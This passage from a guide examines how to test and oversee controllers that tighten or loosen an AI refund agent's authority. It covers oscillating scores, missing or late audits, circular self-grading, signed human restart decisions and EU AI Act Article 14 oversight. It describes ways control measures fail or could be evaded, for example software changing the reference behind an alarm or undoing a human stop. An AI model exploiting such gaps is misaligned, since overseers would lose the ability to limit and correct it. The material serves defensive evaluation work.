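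TRAP's developers have not tested it on oscillating inputs, but its rule is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the score keeps repeating 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.45. Each fall of 0.15 drops the agent from level 3 to level 2, and the third score of 0.60 returns it to level 3 just before the next fall. In every four intervals, the agent changes level twice and holds level 3 for only one interval, although its score matches that level in three.

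Missing signals can be more dangerous. If the software treats a missing audit as a harm rate of 0%, the controller raises the limit by €10. Two evenings without an audit would take the limit from €34 back to €50 while the fraud continued. Old results can do similar damage if the software treats them as new. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) includes stale and contradictory evidence among the attacks in its benchmark for a system that checks agents' actions.

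Tests for false alarms need to distinguish changes in the agent from changes in its surroundings. Zhu and Chang's drift detector raised no alarms on the 15 fault-free samples at its reference level of demand, but it raised 29 on the 30 fault-free samples at two other levels, where demand had changed. Counting those 29 as false alarms would give a rate of 64% across all 45 samples, even though the surroundings had changed in every case. The shop should therefore simulate an ordinary month and a busy January separately, and treat a January alarm as a reason to check whether the reference period is out of date.

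### What to measure

The next table shows two runs of the controller after a sudden rise in fraud that calls for cutting the limit from €50 to €34. The controller has a gain of €10 per percentage point, and the calculation ignores random variation. The audit results arrive the same evening in one run and a day late in the other.

| Measure | Same evening | One day late |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restrict: days until the first cut | 1 | 2 |
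| Excess authority: days with the limit more than €1 too high | 4 | 3 |
| Overshoot: how far the limit falls below €34 | €0 | €4 |
| Recovery time: days until the limit is within €1 of €50 after the fraud ends | 4 | 3 |
| Harm: wrong refunds beyond the target, in total | 16 | 16 |
| Lost work: days with the limit more than €1 too low during the fraud | 0 | 3 |

The late results look better on two measures because the controller keeps cutting or raising the limit at full speed for an extra day. The total harm is the same because integral control changes the limit in proportion to the total error, and both runs need the same €16 cut. But the delayed run causes 20 extra wrong refunds in its first three days and later offsets some of them by sending too many honest claims to the clerk.

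A controller can score well on some measures by doing nothing. The TRAP researchers calculated stability as the share of intervals in which the agent's level stayed the same. A policy that never changes the level scores a perfect 1, and TRAP scored above 0.99 in the gradual tests because it almost never acted. The time to restrict is undefined in a run where the controller never restricts the agent. The shop should report the number of such runs, since an average over the others would leave out the worst failures.

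### Circular evaluation

The simulator's designers know that €34 is the right limit because they know the true harm rate. TRAP's measure of excess authority relies on TRAP's own score, so it has no such outside reference. If fraud doubled the harm but left the estimates of trust, stability and risk unchanged, the measure would still show no excess authority. The researchers list this as a limitation.

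An evaluation is circular when it grades a controller by the same score that drives it. The simulation in *TrustChain-Review* (2026), a proposal for AI-assisted code review, is partly circular because the system's current trust state counts toward each round's grade. The simulation also leaves out production failures and defects found after the code goes into use.

Related models can create a similar problem. In *MI9* (2025), which describes a system for governing agents at runtime, models from Google's Gemini family both simulated the agents' logs and judged how well the system handled them. *Position* (2026) would class such verdicts as self-assessment, since models from one family share training data and failure modes. It also warns against averaging scores across measures. Scores of 0.92, 0.41, 0.95 and 0.88 average 0.79, which hides the failure on the second measure, so the shop shouldn't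 combine its six measures into one grade.

The remedy is a measure of harm that is never fed to the controller. In a simulation, this is the simulator's record of wrong refunds. In service, the shop can have people audit a second random sample without knowing the limit, the trust score or the controller's reading. This sample has to be as large as any other sample used to measure a rare harm. The auditors should also look at each customer's payments together, to catch refunds paid in instalments.

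Two further precautions make it harder to adjust a test to fit its answers. *VeriWeave Govern* fixed the predictions of the systems it compared before consulting the human labels. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) checks an agent's claim of success against the actual outcome, reruns the benchmark's grader on the saved output, and repeats the agent's run to see whether the score holds.

A simulation can still be circular even if it records harm independently. If the designers program the agent to behave better under tighter limits, as Su did with stricter audits, only the live stages can show whether a real agent would do the same.

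### Running on live data

In shadow running, the controller's proposals don't change the limit in force, so they would move further and further from it, as they do in a replay. To prevent this, the shop can start each evening's calculation from the limit in force and judge each proposed change separately. This stage mainly tests the sensors. It shows how often audits arrive late, which busy days set off the drift alarm, and where the controller and the person setting the limit disagree. It should last long enough to include a model update.

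For the limited release, the shop could let the controller set the limit for a random 10% of customers and keep a fixed limit for the rest. With only 100 cases a day, chance typically moves the daily harm rate by about one percentage point, so a controller that adjusts daily would move the limit by about €10 a day in response. The shop should adjust the limit every ten days, after 1,000 cases, so that the test doesn't mostly measure how the controller responds to chance.

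The comparison isn't perfect, because both groups use the same clerks and a fraud ring may move to the group with the higher limit. The shop should decide in advance which results would end the trial. It should also count the honest claims that the controller sends to clerks. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) includes this burden among the criteria for evaluating a control, and Koch warns that people will bypass a control that makes the system too hard to use.

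| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The controller reacts only to sudden declines | Excess authority lasts much longer when the same decline is gradual | Add a trigger based on how low the score is |
| The level follows every oscillation | Frequent promotions, each soon followed by a demotion | Require more good results or a longer stay at each level |
| Missing results count as good ones | The limit rises on days without an audit | Hold the limit, and lower it if the gap lasts |
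| Results arrive late | The limit swings while average harm looks normal | Reduce the gain or adjust less often |
| False alarms accumulate | The limit falls although independent audits find no change | Raise the alarm threshold, or let the limit recover slowly |
| A new model responds differently | A cut in the limit has much more or less effect than before | Return to a low limit, discard old estimates and repeat the tests |
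| The evaluation is circular | The controller's reading is on target, but the second audit finds more harm | Correct the sensor before changing the gain |

### Choosing the target and loosening the limits

A controller that passes these tests can hold the harm rate near 1%, but no test can show that 1% is the right target. The target determines how many wrong refunds the shop will accept in return for paying honest customers quickly. The person accountable for the losses should choose both the target and the outer caps. Koch's method requires a named owner for every control and a record of what the control did.

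Koch also considers a control suitable for automatic enforcement if the software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is precise and needs little judgement, and mistakes are hard to undo. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, software can check that every purchase above €5,000 has an approval, but people have to judge whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly. Koch has not tested the method on a deployed agent.

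The criterion about irreversible mistakes supports automatic blocking, because a person may arrive too late, but it doesn't support automatic loosening. The refund controller can still raise the limit up to the €50 cap, but a person should decide whether to raise the cap or restore a tool that can delete data. To keep a long queue from influencing that decision, the shop could require approval from someone outside the refund team and let the new cap take effect the next day. In a genuine Christmas rush, some honest customers would have to wait a day.

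### Restarting a halted agent

When a drift alarm stops the agent and stays on, the system may be unable to continue or restart on its own. Continuing would mean ignoring the alarm, and if the software could change the reference behind the alarm, it could clear any alarm. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, leaves the decision to continue or restart to a named person and has it recorded in an Accountability Proof Block.

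The system first tries to recover automatically. If that fails, it assembles the evidence: the drift reading, the time, the cause of the halt, a unique event number, and digital fingerprints of the approved baseline and the agent's log. A person from a registered list adds a decision, the reasons for it and its scope, and signs everything with a private key. There are three possible decisions:

- Resume: the agent may restart once, within the stated scope.
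- Deny: the action in question stays permanently forbidden.
- Recalibrate: the approved baseline may change.

The software can't forge the signature without the key, and any later change to the evidence or the decision invalidates it. A stricter version requires several people to sign. The shop might let one supervisor resume gift-card refunds but require two signatures to change the baseline.

Fernandez tested the procedure only in simulation. In the main test, a program stood in for the language model over ten runs of 1,000 steps each. The system halted 3,812 times. It recovered automatically from 2,012 of these halts, and the other 1,800 ended with a signed block. A rule based on the drift reading, rather than a person, made all 1,800 decisions, and every decision was to resume. With lower thresholds, the same halts led to 1,037 decisions to resume, 727 to deny and 36 to recalibrate. The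 test shows that every halt without automatic recovery ended with a signed block, but it doesn't show whether people would make good decisions.

The simulation also required too many signatures, an average of 18 for every 100 steps. If each step were a refund case, the shop's supervisors would have to sign about 180 blocks a day, and they would probably soon approve them as routinely as users of Claude Code approve prompts.

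In separate tests, the verification software rejected all 1,800 blocks that Fernandez had altered, forged or submitted too late. But a valid block shows only whose key signed the decision, and the key may have been stolen or its owner may have been careless. Fernandez's proof that every halt ends in recovery or a signed decision does not cover cases in which nobody can sign. If the supervisor is asleep, the agent stays halted, so clerks must be able to take over its cases.

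The system also needs a waiting period, which is how long an alarm must last before a person is called. Fernandez proposes setting it between three standard deviations and half the average of the number of steps a model takes to reach the alarm threshold. Gemma 4 took 264 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2, so its waiting period could be between 16 and 132 steps. The smaller Llama 3.2 model took 151 steps, which gives a maximum of about 75. A period of 100 steps would suit Gemma 4 but be too long for Llama 3.2, so the shop would have to measure again after replacing its model. The largest of the six models tested never reached the threshold in 500 steps, so the formula gives no waiting period for it.

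### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

For some agents, the law limits what an organisation may leave to software. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems for recruitment and credit scoring. A refund agent probably falls outside this category. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category merely by adding human oversight.

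The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
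- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

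Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, and it doesn't forbid automatic changes to an agent's limits. An autonomy controller could be part of the oversight measures a provider builds into the system, but it can't replace people, because the Act requires human oversight. The measures have to match the level of autonomy, so the safest reading is that a provider should design them for the highest level the controller can allow, even if the agent starts much lower.

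Under this reading, the responsible person should be able to see the current limit and why it last changed, freeze or lower it, and stop the agent even if the controller fails. A controller that could undo a person's stop would be hard to reconcile with the article. A controller that halted the agent halfway through a refund would be too, because the article calls for stopping in a safe state. A stop button is also little use if the agent can finish a thousand harmful actions before anyone presses it, so the outer caps have to limit what the agent can do in that time.
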